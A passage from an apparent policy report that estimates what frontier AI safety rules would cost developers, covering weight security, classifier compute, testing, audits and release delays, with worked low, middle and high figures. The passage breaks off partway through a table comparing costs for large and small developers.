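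The CMMC average is more likely to underestimate than overestimate the cost of securing model weights. A defence contractor can lock up its sensitive documents, but an AI developer has to keep its weights on thousands of chips that serve customers around the clock. Hundreds of researchers may also want to experiment on them. As an invented example, if 1,000 researchers each cost $1 million a year, including benefits and equipment, and lose 2% of their time to access controls, the developer loses $20 million a year. That is more than twice the CMMC average, and it wouldn't appear in any security budget.

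Some protections are much cheaper than others. Model weights are very large files, so limiting how fast data can leave the system makes stealing them slow and easy to notice. Anthropic introduced such a limit in 2025. It does little to disrupt ordinary research, whereas isolating the weights from outside networks, which RAND recommends at high security levels, would change how everyone works.

The cost therefore doesn't necessarily rise by a fixed percentage with each level. Reaching the middle level mostly means buying known products and hiring good people. Some of the methods required for the top levels don't exist, which is one sign that a forecast will be too low. Estimates for those levels should have a wide range and perhaps no upper limit.

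### Classifiers on live traffic

Some safeguards run whenever a customer uses a model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are smaller AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers for help with dangerous weapons. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

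In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a new version of its classifier system added about 1% to computing use. The system runs a small check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on computing for its customers, the new version would cut the cost from $237 million to about $10 million.

These figures come from Anthropic and cover only a narrow set of dangerous topics, and classifiers for more topics would add to the cost. But the drop is the clearest example here of how quickly the cost of an AI safeguard can change. An official who used the 2025 figure for a rule taking effect in 2026 would have overestimated the cost 24-fold. Earlier officials similarly overestimated the cost of replacing CFCs before manufacturers found a substitute. If the law had specified the older method, though, developers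 would still bear its higher cost.

A developer evaluates a model a limited number of times but pays to run classifiers on every request, so classifier costs rise with sales. A percentage of serving costs therefore describes them more usefully than a cost per model.

### Prices by practice

The table uses the invented developer with $5 billion in yearly research spending where a source gives no total of its own.

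| Practice | Source and date | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra internal evaluation | The Future Society, 2023 | €507,500 per model | 0.11% of a €457 million investment |
| Outside evaluation | The Future Society, 2023 | €160,900 per model | 0.04% of the same |
| Documentation and quality management | The Future Society, 2023 | €360,000 per model | 0.08% of the same |
| Six assessors on site all year | Calculated from the 2023 day rate | $4 million a year | 0.08% of research spending |
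| Computing for one run of GAIA | Hugging Face, 2026 | $2,829 | Under 0.0001% of research spending |
| Computing for 21,730 long runs | Calculated from Hugging Face, 2026 | $4 million | 0.08% of research spending |
| Security against capable attackers | US Defense Department forecast, 2023 | $8.3 million a year over five years | 0.17% of research spending |
| Classifiers, first version | Anthropic, January 2025 | 23.7% more computing | 23.7% of the computing for customers |
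| Classifiers, later version | Anthropic, January 2026 | About 1% more computing | About 1% of the same |
| Five EU requirements for a high-risk product | Renda and colleagues, 2021 | €29,277 a year | 17% of a €170,000 product |
| Similar UK rule, including certification | Frontier Economics, 2023 | £28,252–33,906 per product | 19–22% of the same product |

The shares have different denominators, so they can't be added. The last two rows concern ordinary AI products and are there only for comparison.

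### The cost of a month's wait

Delay can cost much more than everything in the table, as The Future Society's figures show. A company that has put €457 million into a model, and could earn 10% a year on that money elsewhere, loses €3.8 million for each month the model earns nothing. That is almost four times the €1.03 million that The Future Society estimated for all the compliance work.

A fuller calculation starts from what the company would have earned. The invented developer has $20 billion in yearly revenue, or $1.67 billion a month. A law makes it wait a month before releasing a new model:

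1. Count the days that the law adds. If engineers need three of the four weeks anyway to prepare the launch, the law adds one week.
2. Estimate the extra revenue from the new model. Customers continue to pay for the old one in the meantime, so the company does not lose its whole revenue. If the new model would raise revenue by 10%, a month's delay costs $167 million in sales.
3. Subtract what the company would have spent to serve those customers. If that is half, the loss is $83 million.
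4. Add the customers who leave for a competitor. If the company loses 2% of its revenue for a year, it loses another $200 million after subtracting the cost of serving them.
5. Decide whether later models will be late too. If they will, the company runs a month behind its old schedule for as long as the delay lasts.

The last step can matter most. Suppose the company's monthly revenue would have doubled over the year, from $1.67 billion to $3.33 billion. If it fell a month behind, it would earn each month only what it would otherwise have earned the month before. Over a year, the lost revenue would equal the whole increase of $1.67 billion, or about $830 million after subtracting the cost of serving customers.

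| What happens during the month | Cost of delay | Share of research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Launch preparation takes the whole month anyway | $0 | 0% |
| The law adds one week | About $20 million | 0.4% |
| The law adds a month, and later models are on time | $83 million | 1.7% |
| The same, and 2% of revenue goes to competitors for a year | $283 million | 5.7% |
| Every later model is a month late, with revenue doubling | About $830 million in the first year | 17% |

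The law and the length of the wait are the same in every row. The differences come from facts about the company and its market, which is why estimates of delay vary much more than estimates of staff or computing. Someone who wants to show that a rule is cheap can assume that the tests overlap with other work, while an opponent of the rule can assume that the whole schedule slips.

Much of the loss also depends on whether competitors are delayed too. The loss in step four is smaller if every developer has to wait a month, because customers have less reason to switch, and larger if one country's rule delays only the companies based there. A developer may also be able to release the model elsewhere while it waits. If the rule covers a market with a fifth of the developer's sales, and the developer launches on time everywhere else, the loss in step three falls from $83 million to about $17 million.

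Delays can also benefit the developer, for example by letting it find a fault before customers do. On the other hand, the table leaves out the research a developer would lose if it also had to wait before using the model internally.

An estimate should include the cost of idle chips only if the chips actually sit idle during the wait. A developer can use them to train the next model or serve the current one. Adding the full cost of the hardware to the lost sales would usually count the cost of the same month twice.

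Developers could narrow the range using their own records. For each past release, they could check when the model, the testing and the sales preparations were each finished, to see whether testing finished last and by how many days. They could compare sales before and after each launch to see how much the new model brought in. Outsiders rarely see either set of figures, so a legislature that wants a credible estimate of delay probably has to ask developers for them.

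## Testing whether the older cost data apply to frontier AI

The older data come from companies that differ from frontier AI developers in what they spend money on, what they make and whom they compete with. Some of these differences make the older figures too high for AI, and others make them too low. The effect often depends on the duty a rule imposes, so an estimator has to assess each difference separately.

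### Computing takes most of the money

Security rules and safety certification mostly add to engineers' working hours, and those hours are a minority of an AI developer's spending. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, published in February 2026, found that computing cost three AI companies more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined. These are the shares behind that finding:

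| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Computing for research | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they went public. Epoch AI relied on press reports for Anthropic and could not separate staff from other costs, so 30% is an upper limit on Anthropic's staff share.

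This lowers the estimate for any duty that mainly takes staff time. Suppose a rule covers a tenth of Anthropic's staff and adds 70% to their working hours. Even if staff accounted for the whole 30%, total spending would rise by only 0.1 × 0.7 × 30%, or 2.1%.

The shares change quickly, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Its operating costs were therefore about $17 billion, with 53% going to computing and 47% to staff and other costs. Some of the change may be due to the two years' figures coming from different kinds of accounts. But an estimator who still put staff and other costs at 30% would underestimate the cost of a staff-heavy rule by more than a third.

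The older data don't help estimate the cost of duties that use computing, because avionics makers and defence contractors had no comparable expense. Anthropic used most of its first-half computing for research and development and less than a third to serve customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in one week of July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

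A rule that set a minimum share for safety could therefore cost far more than any staffing rule. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If Anthropic spent $5 billion on research computing in six months (a round assumption), raising safety's share from 6% to 33% would take $1.35 billion, or about 8% of its operating costs. None of the laws now in force sets a minimum share.

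Computing also costs more at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to two items, including $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. According to the company's filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), that computing "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. A rule that demands a lot of extra testing within a few months would push developers to buy computing at these higher prices. With two years' notice, they could include the testing in their long-term contracts.

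### Trained models have no written requirements

Certification under DO-178C starts from written requirements, which a trained model does not have. Developers choose the data and the training method, but the resulting behaviour is spread across billions of numbers that no engineer wrote. Those numbers cannot be traced to requirements, and they contain no decisions for a test-coverage measure such as MC/DC to cover.

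A multiplier for the higher assurance levels may not exist for trained models. The multipliers for Level A or EAL 7 describe how much more work it takes to finish a known procedure, and no such procedure exists for a trained model.

A developer can still test a model's behaviour statistically, and here it is possible to see how the price rises. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The test runs that Hugging Face priced cost an average of $1.84 each, which gives these figures:

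| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,500 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $5.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $5.5 billion |

The last row has the same one-in-a-billion figure that aviation regulators use for catastrophic failures, though theirs is per flight hour. Testing to that level would cost more than the invented developer's entire $5 billion annual research budget, and the result would hold only if the tests resembled real use. Someone trying to misuse a model looks for the one request in a million that works, so a low average failure rate is little evidence that the model is protected against such attempts.

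Much of what surrounds a model is ordinary software, including the servers, the access controls and the system that limits how fast data can leave. Engineers can write down and test the requirements for these parts, so the older cost multipliers apply to them, though this code is a small part of a developer's budget.

The effect on the estimate depends on what the law requires. SB 53 requires a developer to write a framework and follow it. That is a procedural duty, so the cost of the aviation standard's strictest checks would overstate the cost of complying. If a licensing law required proof that a model was safe to some stated probability, a developer might be unable to comply and would then lose all the income from the model. That loss can't be expressed as a percentage of added effort, so an estimator should state it separately, as the probability that a model never gets approval.

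### Cost per line and cost per release

COCOMO II and the aviation figures measure cost against lines of code. Most AI safety duties recur with each model release, and the number of lines in a training program has little to do with how dangerous the model is or how long it takes to test. An estimator therefore has to convert the older percentages into a cost per release and multiply by the number of releases.

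The number of models to count is uncertain because models come in families. Casper and colleagues point out that two models may differ only by a little extra training, and that checking both may be redundant. They suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or model families instead of single models. If a developer releases three new models and twelve updates a year, and thorough testing costs $4 million each time, a law that covers every release requires $60 million of testing a year, or 1.2% of $5 billion in research spending. A law that covers only the new models requires $12 million, or 0.24%.

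Aircraft software changes slowly compared with frontier AI, so the older data don't show what it costs a company to repeat a process fifteen times a year. Repeats are probably cheaper, as they were for Common Criteria evaluations. The EU Code also exempts closely similar models from outside evaluation, which would lower the cost further.

The choice of unit also affects the denominator. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. There is no agreed way to divide those experiments among models. Epoch AI also found that final training runs took up a larger share of research computing at MiniMax than at Z.ai. A compliance cost per release can therefore look large or small relative to "the cost of the model", depending on how much shared research the estimator assigns to that model. Dividing a year's compliance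 cost by that year's research spending avoids the problem.

### New standards cost the most at first

Most of the older figures describe rules that companies already knew well. DO-178B was seven years old when the FAA's survey team asked developers about it, and the GDPR followed a 1995 law. AI safety rules are new, so the base rates probably understate costs in the first year or two. A rough adjustment is 50%, since complying with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cost companies about that much more in the first year than in 2006.

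Costs don't always fall afterwards. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, gives nuclear power as an example of costs rising instead. Much of the rise in the cost of nuclear electricity came from safety rules that grew stricter and kept changing. Quality-assurance requirements make builders pay extra even for ordinary materials. One estimate puts this premium at 23% of the cost of concrete and 41% of the cost of steel.

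A developer learns to comply cheaply only if the rule stays the same, and AI rules probably won't, because legislators keep rewriting their drafts and testers have to invent new tests as models improve. However, Anthropic greatly cut the cost of running its classifiers within a year, a faster fall than any in the aviation record. It could do so because no law specified which method to use. An estimator might add half to the first year's cost for a duty with stable wording, but if regulators are still redefining the duty, it is safer to assume that the cost does not fall.

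### A few very large developers

The GDPR covers millions of firms, most of them small, and the smallest bore the heaviest burden. Frontier AI rules apply to a handful of companies with billions of dollars to spend. The fixed cost of writing a framework or building a reporting system is tiny relative to those budgets, so this difference lowers the estimate for AI rules.

Two comparisons help test how far the older cost data apply to frontier AI. First-year Sarbanes-Oxley compliance, one of the most notorious compliance bills of its time, cost the surveyed companies about 0.09% of average revenue. The Institute for Law and AI's paper quotes a figure of 1.34% for the share of labour costs that an average firm spends on regulatory work of every kind. Applying that percentage to the whole $2.9 billion that Anthropic spent on staff and other things in 2025 gives $39 million, or 0.4% of its total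 expenses.

The size argument is weaker for two groups of duties. The costs of testing and outside evaluation rise with the number and capability of a developer's models, so they are not really fixed. The heaviest duties, such as resident examiners and licensing, are designed to apply only to the largest companies. No firm in the GDPR data faced either of these, and in the aviation data the equivalent cost was large for companies of every size.

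Smaller developers are also close behind the largest. Testing that costs $4 million would be 0.04% of Anthropic's 2025 expenses but 1.3% of what MiniMax spent in nine months. If a law's threshold were low enough to cover companies of MiniMax's size, the older data on small firms would become relevant.

### Costs that rivals share

In most of the older examples, a company's rivals faced the same rule. Every maker of airliner software has to satisfy the same regulators, and the GDPR covers anyone who sells to people in the EU. Companies in that position can all raise prices to cover the cost of complying. An AI law may cover some developers and miss others, such as a foreign company that lets anyone download its model's weights.

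Research cited by the economist Li Gan found that when language models become 1% more expensive, customers use only slightly more than 1% less of them in the short run. If that holds for the whole market and every developer raises prices by 2% to cover a new rule, usage falls by about 2% and revenue hardly changes. A developer that raises prices alone will lose more usage, because its customers can switch to competitors. If it loses 10% of its usage (an invented figure), its revenue falls by about 8%. A company with $20 billion in revenue would then lose about $1.6 billion a year because of a rule that directly cost it $400 million.

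A race to build better AI models works in a similar way. Gan mentions a model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager in which racing developers divide the computing they buy between safety and performance, and another by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which firms choose between safety and speed. A developer that is alone in moving computing into safety spends money and falls behind its rivals, but if all of them do it, each spends the money and roughly keeps its place.

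Developers' own statements fit this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators but will slow its research only if the whole industry does. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures, including how it divides its computing, to shift if developers coordinated. Companies have an obvious reason to say that acting alone would put them at too great a disadvantage, so these statements are weaker evidence than a measured loss. Gan notes that Anthropic has already delayed some releases and limited the early availability of others so that its safety measures could keep up, and the baseline should include those delays.

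Gan's own paper, Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, helps to price the computing itself. It describes one developer that divides its computing among research on stronger models (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). Over 18 months the developer goes from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts. Extra safety computing has to come from one of the other two uses:

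1. If it comes from customers, they get less service now, but every new model arrives on time.
2. If it comes from research, customers keep their service, but every later model arrives late. Each percentage point moved delays the end of the 18 months by about 0.11 months.

The model assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power and that the developer's stock of chips doubles every six months, so halving the research share delays the end by 4.1 months rather than 18. By the same formula, doubling the safety share to 10% at the expense of research would delay it by about 0.6 months.

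For customers, the better source of safety computing depends mainly on what happens to the research computing once the developer no longer needs it. If customers can use most of it straight away, they lose a lot when the developer finishes late, so the safety computing should come from customers. If they can't, research should give up some computing too. In the baseline, the answer changes when customers get 63.5% of all computing afterwards.

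A larger research share also makes delay cheaper, and above 63.5% research is the cheaper source whatever happens at the end. According to Anthropic's filing, at least 73% of its first-half computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that were research, extra safety computing should come from research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below the threshold. The threshold also depends heavily on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, and it ranges from 37% to 240% under different assumptions about that.

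The model covers a single developer and represents competition only as a rule that no new capability may arrive more than 12 months late. It leaves out competitors' reactions, so the paper can't estimate how much a developer loses when they use its delay to catch up. The paper does suggest that a developer who moved a few percentage points of its computing into safety would use up only a small part of a 12-month lead.

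The older data are a fair guide to what a law will cost if it covers every serious competitor. If it covers only some, the loss of customers to the others can be several times the direct cost, and none of the older multipliers include that loss.

### Projects that nobody finished

Researchers usually measure the cost of a rule on projects that were completed, such as the Brazilian flight control program and the products in the Common Criteria figures. Companies that dropped a product because certification looked too expensive contributed no hours to these data. Similarly, two in five of the curriculum teams in Kahneman's story gave up, and an average over the teams that finished would leave them out.

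Suppose ten companies each plan a product that costs 100 to build and would earn 120. A new rule adds 50 to the cost. Seven pay it and finish, and a researcher who studies only those seven reports a 50% increase in cost. The other three give up after spending 80 each. Without the rule each would have gained 20, so the rule has cost each of them 100. The average cost across all ten is 65, which is 30% more than the researcher's figure.

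Compliance budgets omit the losses from products that developers abandon because of the rules. Including those losses would raise the estimate, but by less for frontier models than for most software, because a developer is unlikely to abandon a model that has already cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. It could instead keep the model for internal use or not release it in a region with strict rules, and its compliance budget would omit those losses too. These omissions matter most for rules that require approval before release, since approval can be refused, and hardly at all for documentation rules.

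Some selection effects bias the reported costs upward. The FAA paid for its survey because companies had complained about cost, and people who have had a bad experience with a rule are more likely to answer questions about it. Nobody has measured whether this upward bias is larger than the downward one.

### Machine-checked proofs

All the older figures assume that people do the work. For the strictest kind of software assurance, that has begun to change.

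seL4 is the core of an operating system, with fewer than 10,000 lines of C code. Verifying it, which means proving mathematically that the code does what its specification says, took researchers about 20 person-years. At 220 working days a year, that is roughly two lines per person per day, on top of the time it took to write them. Almost half of the effort went into general tools, and the researchers expected that a similar project would take about six person-years.

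In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found in the code. COSECMO's figures for EAL 7 were already doubtful, and are now also out of date for software that an AI system can verify.

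Multiplying 123 libraries by 20 person-years would overstate the saving, because the seL4 proof covers the whole behaviour of the kernel, while most of the new proofs cover narrower properties. One, for example, shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, on inputs up to a set size. Someone also has to decide which properties matter and check that the formal statement means what the engineers intended. Heimdahl and colleagues' warning about wrong assumptions applies to AI-written proofs as much as to human ones.

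These proofs also concern ordinary code. They could make it much cheaper to secure the systems that store and serve model weights, so they lower the estimated cost of that duty. They can't show that a model won't help someone build a weapon, because nobody can write "will not help" as a formal property of a trained model.

### Rules that wait for automation

The Institute for Law and AI's paper argues more broadly that AI systems will soon do much of the work of complying with rules, including searching a model for flaws, running safety evaluations, defending computer systems, filing reports, training employees and corresponding with regulators. It was written by people who say they generally disagree about how much to regulate AI but agree on this point. If they are right, cost forecasts based on human hours will be too high for rules that start in a few years. The paper compares this with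 the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, which turned out much cheaper to comply with than officials first estimated, largely because renewable energy became cheaper.

One proposal is to use "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI tools could do the compliance work for less than a set cost. This would limit the harm from regulating too early and help small companies, which find compliance harder to afford.

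The paper lists three kinds of work that AI systems would not make much cheaper. Some duties are physical, such as guarding a data centre. Some must be done by people, for example when a law requires human testers. Others consist of waiting, such as a six-month pause before a developer may publish a model's weights, which automation cannot shorten.

Delay is often the largest cost, so automating staff work may reduce the total by only a little. Suppose a rule costs a developer $10 million in staff time and $83 million in lost sales from a month's delay, the latter figure taken from the invented example in the previous section. If AI systems take over 60% of the staff work at a tenth of its cost, the staff bill falls to $4.6 million, but the total falls only from $93 million to $87.6 million, or by about 6%. Automation would save much more if it also shortened the delay by speeding up testing.

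Several other problems limit how much an estimator should subtract. The automated work uses computing power, which developers are short of. A developer's own model can't provide an independent check on its successor, so outside evaluators would need their own tools and perhaps their own models. Officials would also have to automate their work, as the authors acknowledge. Otherwise developers would file reports faster than the agency could read them.

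A trigger also creates a timing problem. The AI system that can run a safety evaluation unaided may be the kind of system the rule is meant to control, and the rule would then start too late. According to Rijo, Anthropic's filing says the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. If so, compliance work will become cheaper at about the same time as each week of delay becomes more expensive. Someone also has to decide when the tools are good enough, and the companies that know most about them are the ones the rule would apply to once it started.

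A reasonable estimate for the next year or two would lower the staff cost of documentation, reporting and routine testing by roughly a quarter to a half, and leave the costs of delay, physical security and outside evaluators' time unchanged. The size of the reduction is a judgement, because nobody has published measurements of the saving.

### How well each kind of data fits

The ratings below are judgements based on the differences above. "Good" means the older duty resembles the AI duty and costs money in the same way. "Fair" means the work is similar but the older cost figure needs a large adjustment. "Poor" means the figure is of little use for estimating what the AI duty would cost.

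Certification data never rate better than fair, because certification depends on written requirements. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline is the closest precedent for incident reports, but the privacy data rate only fair there because the studies don't separate the cost of reporting from the law's other costs. For securing weights, the security data rate good only for attackers up to the level of criminals and dishonest employees.

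| AI duty | Security data | Certification data | Privacy data | Main adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Poor | Fair | Fair | Down, because developers are large |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Fair, for staff time only | Poor | Poor | Up, to add computing |
| Document each model | Good | Fair | Fair | Multiply by the number of releases covered; down for automation |
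| Report incidents | Poor | Poor | Fair | Up until regulators settle what counts |
| Secure model weights | Good, then poor against capable states | Poor | Fair | Up for researchers' lost time; down for machine-checked proofs |
| Admit outside evaluators | Good | Fair | Poor | Up if qualified evaluators are scarce |
| Obtain approval before release | Fair | Poor | Poor | Up for delay, and further if rivals don't have to wait |

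## A worked estimate for a frontier AI developer

Take an invented developer that spends $10 billion a year, about what Anthropic spent in 2025. It is a new example, separate from the invented company with $20 billion in revenue. Even $10 billion is modest by now. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But Epoch AI has broken down Anthropic's 2025 spending, which makes a developer of that size easier to model:

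| Category | Share | Amount | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research | 42% | $4.2 billion | Sourced |
| Computing for customers | 28% | $2.8 billion | Sourced |
| Staff | 25% | $2.5 billion | Assumed; sourced upper limit of 30% |
| Everything else | 5% | $0.5 billion | Assumed; the remainder |

### Where the 50% belongs

If a safety requirement adds 50% to the effort of building software, the 50% applies to people's working time. It doesn't apply to the developer's whole $10 billion budget, most of which goes on chips and electricity. Multiplying the whole budget by 50% would wrongly put the rule's cost at $5 billion a year, twice what the developer pays its entire staff.

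The formula for the cost of a rule applies the 50% only where it belongs:

1. Staff cost 25% of spending, or $2.5 billion.
2. The rule covers 40% of staff work, or $1 billion.
3. It adds 50% to that work, which makes $500 million, or 5% of spending.
4. The developer already does 60% of what the rule requires. The remaining 40% costs $200 million, or 2% of spending.

The estimate has fallen 25-fold, and the multiplier is still 1.5.

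The last step assumes that the 50% applies to a developer starting from nothing. If the multiplier starts from ordinary good practice, as the 1.87 for weapon systems does, the estimate is between $200 million and $500 million.

### Inputs for three packages of rules

A real law would also require computing, outside review and security. The three packages below are cumulative, so each includes the duties of the one before:

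- Transparency and reporting: a published safety framework, documentation for each model and incident reports.
- Testing and outside assessors: tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse, and outsiders who check the results.
- Approval and high security: permission from a government agency before each new model's release, and protection of the model's weights against very capable attackers.

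The assumed share of staff in scope is 5% for the first package, 20% for the second and 40% for the third. Most of the other inputs have a low, a middle and a high value.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added effort for staff in scope | 25% | 50% | 90% | Range sourced from security studies; middle assumed |
| Fraction not already done | 20% | 40% | 60% | Assumed |
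| Computing for tests, per year | $12 million | $60 million | $300 million | Price per run sourced; amount of testing assumed |
| Safeguards, as a share of computing for customers | 1% | 1% | 5% | 1% sourced from Anthropic; 5% assumed |
| Outside review, per year | $1 million | $4 million | $20 million | Low and middle sourced; high assumed |
| Security equipment and services, per year | $8 million | $50 million | $200 million | Low sourced from the CMMC forecast; others assumed |
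| Working time that other staff lose to access controls | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | Assumed |

The low end of the added effort matches Venson's survey.

The values for tests reuse the earlier example of three new models and twelve updates a year, at $4 million of computing per round. The low value leaves out the updates. The high value assumes each round takes five times as much computing, as it might if testers move to longer tasks.

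The prices for outside review come from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. It gives a price of $300,000 to $600,000 for the cheapest level, an audit lasting weeks to a few months, and $1 million or more for the second. The top two levels need continuous access and special technical checks, and could cost several million dollars a year. The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to all these prices. The middle value of $4 million would also pay for six assessors on site all year at The Future Society's day rate. The estimate counts these fees in full because subtracting the cost of the developer's existing agreements would hardly change the totals.

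The third package's 40% of staff already includes the security engineers, so to avoid double counting, the security line covers only equipment, services and the time lost by the other 60% of staff. Those staff cost $1.5 billion a year, so losing 2% of their time would cost $30 million.

### Low, middle and high costs

With these inputs, each package has the following yearly cost in millions of dollars, with the low, middle and high values in that order:

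| | Transparency and reporting | Testing and outside assessors | Approval and high security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 / 25 / 68 | 25 / 100 / 270 | 50 / 200 / 540 |
| Computing for tests | | 2 / 24 / 180 | 2 / 24 / 180 |
| Computing for safeguards | | 6 / 11 / 84 | 6 / 11 / 84 |
| Outside review | | 1 / 4 / 20 | 1 / 4 / 20 |
| Security | | | 16 / 80 / 275 |
| Total before delay | 6 / 25 / 68 | 34 / 139 / 554 | 75 / 319 / 1,099 |
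| Share of spending | 0.06% / 0.25% / 0.7% | 0.3% / 1.4% / 5.5% | 0.7% / 3.2% / 11% |

The $200 million from the first calculation is the middle estimate of staff costs for the third package. Staff time is the largest item in every middle estimate, even though computing takes 70% of the developer's budget. This is because the rules mostly require work by people, and the developer already does some of the testing and runs some of the safeguards.

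The range between the low and high columns is too wide, because the low column assumes that every input is favourable at once and the high column assumes that every input is unfavourable. For the staff cost of the third package, the high value multiplies the middle value by 1.8 for added effort and by 1.5 for work not already done, or 2.7 in total. If the two inputs vary independently, their combined factor is about 2.0, found by squaring the logarithm of each factor, adding the squares, taking the square root and converting back from a logarithm. The same method divides the middle value by 2.7 instead of 4 on the low side, so the range narrows from $50–540 million to about $75–410 million. The wider range is still safer for a vaguely worded law, because vague wording could raise several inputs together.

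### A one-month and a three-month delay

The cost of delay depends on revenue. Anthropic's revenue was less than half of its spending in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was $33.2 billion and its operating loss was $1.3 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's stock-market filing. Revenue therefore covered about 96% of operating costs. This estimate gives the invented developer $10 billion in annual revenue, or $833 million a month, so that its ratio of revenue to spending is close to Anthropic's in 2026.

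In the middle case, each of the three new models a year would raise revenue by 10%. Releasing a model a month late would lose $83 million in sales. Half of that would have been spent on serving the extra customers, so the net loss is $42 million per model, or $125 million a year across the three.

The high case is based on how fast the leading companies grow. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026. If the developer's revenue triples in a year and all of that growth comes from new models, running a month behind schedule reduces its revenue by about 8.7%. That is $875 million in lost sales, or $437 million after subtracting the cost of serving customers. Running three months behind reduces revenue by 24%, a loss of $1.2 billion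 after the same subtraction.

| Wait before each new model | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $0 | $125 million | $437 million |
| Three months | $125 million | $375 million | $1.2 billion |

The low value for one month assumes that preparing the launch takes a month anyway. The low value for three months assumes that preparation takes one of those months and that each new model raises revenue by only 5%.

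In the middle case, a three-month wait costs more than everything else in the third package combined. Including the wait, the package costs $694 million a year, or 6.9% of spending. These figures exclude revenue lost when customers leave for a competitor. If the developer loses 2% of its revenue this way for a year, that adds another $100 million.

The wait can hurt more when it delays one model but not the next, for example because the model fails a test and must retake it. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* notes that GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, too short for its gross profit to cover OpenAI's research spending in the four months before launch. If a model loses three of its four months in the lead and its successor comes out on time, it has one month to earn money as the developer's best product.

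### Which input matters most

To see which guesses matter, an estimator changes one input at a time and leaves the rest at their middle values. The starting point here is the third package with a one-month delay, which costs $444 million a year ($319 million plus $125 million).

| Input | Changed from | To | Yearly cost, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the wait | None | Three months | $319–694 |
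| Growth that new models bring | 5% each | Revenue triples in a year | $382–756 |
| Added effort | 25% | 90% | $344–604 |
| Security | $16 million | $275 million | $380–639 |
| Computing for safeguards | 1% | 23.7% | $444–698 |
| Staff share of spending | 15% | 45% | $364–604 |
| Fraction not already done | 20% | 60% | $326–562 |
| Staff in scope | 20% | 60% | $344–544 |
| Computing for tests | $12 million | $300 million | $425–540 |
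| Outside review | $1 million | $20 million | $441–460 |

The two inputs that describe delay change the estimate most, by about $375 million each. Because they multiply each other, a three-month wait at a developer whose revenue triples brings the total to about $1.5 billion, although neither change alone takes it much past $750 million.

Someone with a week to improve this estimate should therefore spend it on the developer's release calendar. A better multiplier would help less, although added effort is the most important input after the two for delay. The fees of outside assessors could be five times as high without anyone noticing the difference in the total. (They might still matter a great deal if a shortage of assessors lengthened the wait.)

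The low end of the range for safeguards is based on the cost of Anthropic's newer classifiers, and the high end on the cost of its first version. A law that had required the first version in early 2025 would now add about $250 million a year to this estimate.

The staff share is less settled than the spending table suggests. It ranges from 15% at MiniMax to the 45% that Sacra's figures leave for staff and all other costs at Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that research staff account for a quarter to half of the cost of developing a model, but a company also pays to serve its customers. Using the top of that range for the whole company would double the estimated staff cost.

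Changing one input at a time also understates the risk, because the inputs multiply. Raising added effort to 90% adds $160 million to the staff cost, and raising the fraction not already done to 60% adds $100 million, but doing both adds $340 million.

### The same reporting rule at a developer spending $100 million

The middle estimate for the first package, transparency and reporting, was 0.25% of the large developer's spending. For a developer that spends $100 million a year, the same percentage is $250,000, which would not pay for any one of the three fixed tasks listed below.

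The list is based on the assumptions that a person-year of work costs $400,000, that documenting each release takes half a person-year, and that the large developer makes fifteen releases a year and the small one makes two. The cost of the quality management system is The Future Society's estimate of €330,000, converted to dollars.

| Task | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, one person-year | $400,000 | $400,000 |
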